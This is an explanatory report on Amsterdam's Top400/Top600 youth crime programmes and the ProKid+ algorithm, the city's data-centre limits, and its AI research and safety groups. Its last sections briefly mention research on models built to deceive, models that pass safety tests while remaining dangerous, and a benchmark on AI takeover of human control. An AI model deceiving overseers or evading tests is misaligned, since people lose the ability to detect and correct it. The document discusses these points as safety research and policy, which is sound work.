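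An AUC of 0.83 is good accuracy for ranking people, but the share of correct flags can be much lower than 83%. For example, if 200 out of 10,000 young people will become suspects and the tool flags 5% of the others, it would flag about 77 of the 200 and 490 of the other 9,800, assuming the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. About six out of seven flags would be wrong. The test also used police records for both the prediction and the outcome, so heavier policing of a neighbourhood could raise both a young person's score and their chance of being recorded as a suspect.

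Top400 used a later version, ProKid+, which estimated the risk that someone aged 12 to 18 would commit at least one robbery. According to Jansen, its inputs were incidents in which the person was a suspect, incidents at their home address, and their alleged co-offenders. PILP's campaign page *Top 400* also lists being a victim or witness of a crime. Halsema replied that nobody entered the list only as a victim or witness, because the city also required at least one arrest and checked each case by hand. Both accounts can be true, since being a victim could have raised the score of someone who had also been arrested.

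The city added the 125 young people on 1 July 2016. By December, officials had told the mayor that it was hard to explain to parents why children without serious offences were on the list. Staff were told in an internal briefing not to mention ProKid+ or the predicted likelihood of offending. Halsema wrote in 2022 that the city had explained the selection by letter and at parents' meetings. However, an explanation that left out the prediction would have been hard to challenge.

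Amsterdam then dropped ProKid+ because fixed criteria were easier to explain, but it kept the 125 people the tool had helped select on the list for the full two years. This may be why Bits of Freedom's *Fighting for algorithmic justice* (2026) describes two years of algorithmic selection while the city describes a one-off trial. The Top400 list had roughly 200 people on it in 2017, so if all 125 were on it then, the tool had helped select more than half.

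### Did Top600 reduce reoffending?

The city's main evidence that Top600 worked was that people had fewer criminal cases after they entered the programme. According to its monitoring report for 2018, the average fell from 2.12 cases a year in the two years before entry to 1.26 afterwards, a drop of 41%. The city credits the programme with a large effect over its first decade in *Aanpak Top600 en Top400*, on openresearch.amsterdam. But people generally entered at the peak of their criminal activity, so some decline was likely anyway. They also grew older, crime was falling nationally, and the city did not correct for time in prison, when people have little opportunity to reoffend.

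The WODC study, summarised in English in Beijersbergen, Tollenaar and colleagues' *The effectiveness of the Top600 programme* (2023), dealt with these problems by adding a comparison group. It covered 516 people who joined the list between October 2012 and October 2015, and 709 others who had narrowly missed selection or had qualified but never started the programme. The researchers matched people with similar backgrounds and criminal histories, corrected for time in prison and calculated:

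effect = change in the Top600 group − change in the comparison group

General reoffending fell by 20% in the matched Top600 group but fell more in the comparison group. High-impact offending stayed the same in the Top600 group and fell in the comparison group. Both differences were statistically significant.

The study is the best available evidence, but it was not a randomised experiment. Close matches existed for only 43% of the Top600 group, and these people were less serious offenders than the rest. Looser matching that covered up to 90% of the group gave the same result, so the choice of matches probably does not explain the apparent harm. Extra police attention more plausibly explains it, because closely watched people may get caught more often without committing more crimes. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme did not greatly reduce crime than that it increased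 crime.

The study also did not test whether Top600 improved people's lives or kept siblings out of crime. Case managers valued the closer cooperation between agencies but said that housing shortages and waiting lists for care left them with little to offer. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie WODC onderzoek Top600* (2023), Halsema called the main result disappointing but said it did not allow far-reaching conclusions about the whole programme. The results also do not cover Top400, whose members were younger and had less serious records.

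### Jansen's report and the families

Jansen, who had also criticised the algorithm register with Cath, studied more than 4,000 pages of city and police documents from 2014 to 2019 that PILP had obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The documents are good evidence of what officials planned and worried about, but they contain little about the help young people received and nothing from the families.

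Her first concern was that Top400 treated nuisance as a step towards serious crime. She found that officials kept discussing looser criteria because they could not fill 400 places. In a 2017 email, someone pointed out that there was money for 400 people but only 200 on the list, and asked, "Can criteria be stretched?" Halsema denied that political pressure had widened the criteria and argued that the list would have been full if it had. But the city could have widened the criteria and still not reached 400.

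She had a better answer on who was on the list by 2022. Of that year's entrants, 88% were already under a court-ordered criminal measure, and 70% had been arrested for a high-impact crime in the previous year. It is hard to describe such a group as ordinary teenage troublemakers, but these figures do not cover the 125 people added in 2016.

Jansen's second concern was the mixing of care with control. Families may stop trusting teachers and youth workers who pass information to a crime-prevention programme, a worry that schools themselves raised. Case managers reported that police kept asking one young man for his identity papers. Such attention could lead to new suspicions, which could extend a person's time on the list. Halsema replied that these young people already dealt with many agencies and benefited when the agencies worked together. She added that access to care never depended on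 the police or prosecutors.

The third concern was experimentation on young people, especially with ProKid+. Jansen recommended that the police stop developing such tools and have no say in access to care. She also wanted the city to listen to the young people and their parents, and to halt Top400 unless it could fix the problems with privacy, discrimination and access to justice.

Discrimination is the hardest of these to assess. The city did not use ethnicity, nationality or postcode as criteria, but as with Smart Check, other inputs can correlate with them. Jansen found that people on the list were concentrated in poorer neighbourhoods with many migrants, and that the documents had no data on the list's ethnic make-up. Digital Freedom Fund's *Predictive policing of minors* cites research by PILP in which only 11% of the children were white, but does not explain how PILP arrived at the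 figure.

Nirit Peled's documentary *Mothers*, about women whose sons were on Top400, premiered on 10 November 2022, a day before Jansen's report came out. Halsema wrote that the women had clearly met a lot of resistance from the authorities, and that parents had probably missed being informed and involved, especially in the early years. But she defended the programme, saying other parents had told the city it helped them. Bits of Freedom says that nobody properly evaluated Top400 from the perspective of those affected, although *In gesprek met* (Hofstra and Buysse, 2023) studied the experiences of people on both lists.

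### Why the case never reached court

On 21 September 2022, PILP sent the city and its partners a letter of objection on behalf of several organisations, to keep open the option of suing. The coalition's lawyers saw possible breaches of data-protection law, children's rights and the right to private life. The coalition later demanded an end to covert observation by street coaches and to broad information-sharing with schools. It also wanted compensation for the people ProKid+ had selected and an acknowledgement that using ProKid+ had been unethical.

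According to Bits of Freedom, city officials agreed to stop the covert observation and limit what schools shared, and a settlement seemed close. Halsema then refused to approve it because she believed the city had done nothing unlawful. But the city wrote new rules for coaches and schools, which weakened the case, as did the short use of the algorithm. The coalition decided not to sue, fearing that a defeat would legitimise similar programmes elsewhere. Many of those affected also feared becoming visible. The young people selected in 2016 got no compensation, and no court has decided whether their selection was lawful.

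The EU's AI Act would probably not have helped them. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Act does not count a system as AI if it only carries out rules written by people, and staff compile the lists by counting arrests and other records and checking who meets every criterion. ProKid+ comes closer to what the Act bans because it made a statistical prediction about individuals. But the city could argue that selection also required an arrest and a manual check, so it did not rest solely on profiling. The ban also came more than eight years after the trial.

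### The replacement in 2026

By early 2025 Top400 had become Veilig Alternatief ("Safe Alternative"). That February, the region announced that from 2026 a single new method would replace Veilig Alternatief, Top600 and a third programme. Gemeente Amstelveen's *Ontwikkeling Top600* (2025), a letter from a neighbouring municipality that takes part, gives the WODC study as the direct reason for the change. The partners planned to admit nobody in the second half of 2025 while they worked out the details. Amsterdam has since abolished Top600.

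Under the plan, police, city districts, prisons and care providers can nominate people, and the partners decide together whether someone needs a case manager. They combine fixed criteria, such as offences committed, with a reasoned assessment of the person's circumstances, and they review each case regularly instead of waiting two years. The plan drops the aim of keeping siblings out of crime because that aim led outsiders to assume that whole families were criminal. An independent committee is to investigate whether the programme respects people's rights.

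This meets several of Jansen's objections and gives case managers the flexibility they had asked for. But nominations give officials more discretion, and outsiders can check a judgement about someone's circumstances less easily than a count of arrests. Jansen had criticised the original Top400 profile for relying on officials' views of who was a nuisance.

The register entry, last changed on 17 September 2025, still describes the old system and lists Top600 and Veilig Alternatief as in use. It explains the counting and matching clearly but rates the risks of the selection method as low. It does not mention ProKid+.

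## What AI computing, research and safety work does Amsterdam host?

Amsterdam hosts one of Europe's largest clusters of data centres, several university AI institutes and two small organisations concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. The city government has tried to limit the data centres since 2019, and it works with the universities on AI research.

### The limits on data centres

Most data centres in the region are colocation centres, where many organisations rent space for their own servers. Hyperscale centres are much larger and usually serve one technology company. Operators came to Amsterdam largely for its internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to each other. According to *How Data Centers Have Come to Matter* (2025), data centres' electricity demand in Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer rose by 65% between 2017 and 2019. The municipalities could do little to limit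 this growth, because data centres fitted the zoning plans for ordinary business parks and grid companies had to connect them.

On 12 July 2019 both municipalities halted new data centres, citing scarce land and the load on the electricity grid. Liander, the local grid operator, had estimated that data centres could use up to 37% of the city's energy by 2030, according to Global Construction Review's *Amsterdam declares halt datacentre construction*. Marieke van Doorninck, the alderman for sustainability and spatial development, said that municipalities had almost no way to control where the centres went.

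The halt lasted a year. On 17 December 2020 Amsterdam adopted a policy that allowed up to 670 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of extra capacity by 2030, at most 67 a year, in four parts of the city. An MVA measures the load a connection can place on the grid and is roughly a megawatt here. The law firm Stibbe lists the other conditions in *Increasing control of data centre locations*. For example, new centres had to make their waste heat available and draw less than 1.2 units of electricity for every unit their computing equipment used. Haarlemmermeer allowed another 550 MVA.

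These limits were generous. Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres* reports that they roughly matched the industry's own growth estimates. But projects the city had already agreed to, mainly by the operators Equinix and Global Switch, would take up almost all the room until 2025, so the policy restricted newcomers more than overall growth.

The city stopped new projects again in December 2023. In April 2025 it decided to allow no more data centres or expansions, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam not allowing any more data centers in the municipality* (2025). It exempted projects submitted before 28 December 2023 or already in late negotiations, which left four applications under the old rules. The city will reconsider in 2030.

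### What is still going up

The largest exception is in the western port area, where the British developer Pure DC is building three 85-metre towers, all let to Microsoft. The plans date from 2016, before the ban, according to DutchNews.nl's *Massive Amsterdam Microsoft data centre gets green light* (2026). The dates the housing minister gave parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen* (2026) are more awkward for the city, because the project's building permit application was filed on 3 December 2019, during the first halt, and approved on 6 November 2020, after the halt had lapsed and six weeks before the new policy.

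The project also falls outside a national ban on hyperscale data centres, which dates from February 2022 and exempts two areas in the north. The ban covers only centres that have both more than 10 hectares of floor area and a connection of at least 70 megawatts. The three towers together have 99 megawatts but only 2.2 hectares, so they would have been legal as a single building too. Critics say the developer avoided the ban by presenting one data centre as three, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam*. In January 2026 the MP Grinwis asked in a debate whether meeting either condition should be enough for the ban to apply (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen Grinwis*). That would close the gap for tall buildings, and the government has since promised to study whether further rules are needed.

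The towers would use 807 million kilowatt-hours a year, according to the permit application cited in Techzine's *Data center for Microsoft consumes up to 420M liters of industrial water*. All Amsterdam households used 869 million in 2024. On 6 November 2026 activists occupied the building site, some of them to protest Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military.

Equinix got the other large permit in July 2026, for four 60-metre towers in Amsterdam-Zuidoost, a district where the city wants to build thousands of homes. NL Times' *Construction permit granted for massive data center in Amsterdam Zuidoost* (2026) gives a connection of 80 megawatts and annual consumption of 779 million kilowatt-hours. One of these figures must be wrong, since 80 megawatts running all year is only 701 million kilowatt-hours. Equinix will build one tower now and the other three once the high-voltage grid has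 room, which it expects in 2036.

More than 500 people have joined a campaign against the Equinix project. They see no benefit for the neighbourhood and worry about the data centre's water use, which would reach 1.1 billion litres a year. The city told them it would face legal action and penalties if it withdrew the permit, according to DutchNews.nl's *Campaigners call for Amsterdam to pull plug on giant data centre* (2026). Equinix replies that homes, companies and public services need data centres, and it is offering its waste heat for free.

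### Did the limits hold back computing?

The capacity figures in the table come from the trade body Dutch Data Center Association (2021), the trade publication DCD, and the property consultancies CBRE and Knight Frank (*Data Centres Global Forecast Report 2026*, 2026). These sources do not all count the same buildings.

| Amsterdam market | Megawatts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Added in 2020 | 51 | Dutch Data Center Association |
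| Expected to be added in 2021 | 71 | Dutch Data Center Association |
| Added in 2023 | 62 | DCD |
| Added in the year to early 2025 | 0 | CBRE |
| Total in 2025 | 582 | Knight Frank |
| Forecast total for 2027 | 756 | Knight Frank |

The total before the first halt is uncertain. Computer Weekly compares the 2020 limits with the industry's size in 2019 in two ways, one implying about 275 MVA and the other more than 600 MVA.

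Growth slowed, and in 2023 Amsterdam added less than London, Frankfurt, Paris or Dublin. Knight Frank expects it to grow by 30% between 2025 and 2027, compared with more than 70% in London and Paris.

The first halt probably caused some of this damage. The association says investors took the halt as a sign that they were unwelcome, and that international demand moved to other parts of Europe. Edgar van Essen, who runs the local operator Switch Datacenters, told DCD that foreign companies read that Amsterdam was closed and looked no further, although the halt covered only two municipalities. Both are interested parties, but land prices also suggest that the restrictions had an effect. Land for data centres cost €200 to €400 per square metre in 2017 and €1,500 to €1,700 in 2022–23, after the municipalities had limited where operators could build.

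The city's later decisions explain much less. The December 2023 stop on new projects could hardly have emptied the pipeline for 2024, because data centres take years to plan and build. Limited grid capacity is a better explanation. Equinix has a permit for four towers but cannot run the full site until the high-voltage grid has enough capacity, and CBRE lists difficulty in securing power among the reasons for the slowdown across Europe's main markets. Since April 2024, national rules have also given housing, but not commercial data centres, priority for scarce grid capacity. The hyperscale ban has had little effect inside the city, where operators build upwards on small plots.

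The association made a similar point in *DDA disapproves establishment decision by Municipality of Amsterdam*, objecting that grid congestion was already blocking growth and calling the 2023 stop "symbol politics". If that is right, the stop has had little effect on the industry so far, but it would start to matter if it were still in force when the grid has room again.

Much of the data centre construction has moved just outside Amsterdam. Four of the seven hyperscale data centres to be built in the Netherlands are planned for Haarlemmermeer, according to Techzine's *Seven new hyperscale data centers to be built in the Netherlands*, although a judge ruled in April 2026 that the grid there was full. Van der Beek reports in *Switch Datacenters omzeilt bouwstop via vergroeningsplan* (2026) that Switch Datacenters signed an agreement in July 2026 towards a new centre in nearby Uithoorn, despite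 a building stop there. Microsoft and Google are expanding further north, at Middenmeer and Eemshaven. The province of Noord-Holland expects to have 92 data centres by 2030, according to NL Times' *Microsoft data center uses 1% of all Dutch electricity* (2026).

It is unknown how much of Amsterdam's data centre capacity runs AI. CBRE (2026) attributes faster growth in London, Frankfurt, Paris and Amsterdam to AI and hyperscale demand, but it describes the four cities together. The Dutch government has no information on what Microsoft will run in the port towers, because data centre customers do not have to report this. So nobody can say how far the city's limits on data centres have held back AI. A halt to new data centres in Amsterdam would not stop local companies from using AI on servers elsewhere.

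### University research

Amsterdam Science Park, one of the data-centre clusters, is also the centre of the city's AI research. In the University of Amsterdam's Lab42 building there, researchers work alongside companies, which can rent offices. The university is also a member of the Amsterdam AI network, along with the city, the Vrije Universiteit (the city's other research university), hospitals and the national research institute for mathematics and computer science, among others.

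The two Amsterdam universities launched the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a national organisation, in 2018. It works through labs, which the University of Amsterdam defines as research collaborations between a knowledge institution and a partner from industry, government or the non-profit sector. The partner helps pay for a group of doctoral students, who spend several years on questions that interest both sides.

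The city and the Interior Ministry set up the Civic AI Lab with the two universities to study how AI affects equal opportunity in areas such as education, welfare and health. This arrangement gives researchers access to real problems in government, but it also means the city helps fund people who may have to criticise it. The lab's head did warn the city about bias in Smart Check's training data.

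ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of machine-learning researchers with units at universities across Europe. Its Amsterdam unit, at the University of Amsterdam, supports local activities including a causality seminar shared with the Vrije Universiteit and the university hospital, a mentoring scheme for master's students, and an AI safety group. The university describes these activities in *Local AI Initiatives*.

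### AI Safety Amsterdam

Doctoral students at the University of Amsterdam founded that group, AI Safety Amsterdam, in September 2023. Rapid progress in language models had alarmed them, and so had a public letter, signed by some of the university's researchers, warning that AI could threaten human survival. *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary* (Stoop, 2024) reports that by September 2024 the group had grown from a handful of researchers to 60 students and doctoral students. Co-founder Leonard Bereska was surprised that students were more worried than researchers.

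The group teaches a technical course and a governance course, both using material from BlueDot, a nonprofit that designs AI safety courses. The technical course covers alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), interpretability and ways to reduce risk, and ends with a project. The governance course covers regulation and responsible use. The group also holds talks, discussion evenings and hackathons. Bereska personally asked lecturers to include AI safety in their courses, and some agreed. This may be the group's most lasting effect, since it reaches students who would not join a safety group.

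AI Safety Amsterdam's research is on a much smaller scale. The group offers to match students with supervisors and help with master's theses, but its *Research Hub* lists only one supervisor, Leon Eshuijs, and one project, which is still in progress. In that project, master's students study mechanistic interpretability, which examines the inside of a neural network to find out how it represents concepts and reaches its answers.

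Bereska also said that to learn how a model might deceive people, safety researchers need a model that can deceive them, and that making models more capable can make them more dangerous. He compared this to virologists making a virus more harmful to study it. The comparison fits experiments that give a model new abilities better than it fits interpretability, which mostly examines models that already exist.

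AI Safety Amsterdam has links with similar groups at other Dutch universities. One of its advisers, Patrik Bartak, previously helped coordinate the AI safety initiative in Delft, according to the group's *About us* page. The group has also planned joint events and research with other universities.

### The Existential Risk Observatory

The Existential Risk Observatory, which Otto Barten founded in 2021, tries to influence public debate about risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, rather than train researchers. It expects governments to act on such risks only if enough people know about them, so it measures awareness by asking survey respondents which events could cause human extinction and counting how many name AI. In December 2025, 24% of US respondents did.

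An open question avoids suggesting an answer, but it doesn't show how likely people think extinction is, since someone can name AI and still consider the danger remote. In an early study, more of the American and Dutch participants named AI after seeing news items about the risk than before. This is weak evidence of a lasting change of mind, because people readily name something they have just read about.

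The observatory's main policy proposal is a conditional AI safety treaty, which would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on a threshold of computing power, and any AI model whose training exceeds it comes under international oversight.
2. Auditors examine the model, the developer's information security and the way the company is run.
3. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, judges whether the risk is acceptable.
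4. If the risk is too high, the institutes can order a pause, and the countries that signed the treaty must enforce it.

The condition should make the treaty easier to sign, since a government that doubts the danger gives up little unless the institutes find it. But the arrangement then depends on the institutes finding the danger in time. A model could pass its tests and still be dangerous, and developers may learn to build dangerous models with less computing power than the threshold. Audits of security and management offer some protection against the first problem, and governments could lower the threshold to deal with the second, but neither measure helps if the United States or China stays out of the treaty.

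In January 2026 the observatory and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, launched TakeOverBench, a benchmark on the risk that AI systems could take control from humans. A weakness of such benchmarks is that a high score for a dangerous ability does not make a takeover likely. That also depends on whether a system would use the ability and how well people could stop it. The observatory's 2026 project on threat models, which are accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, could help by showing which abilities matter and what else would have to go wrong.
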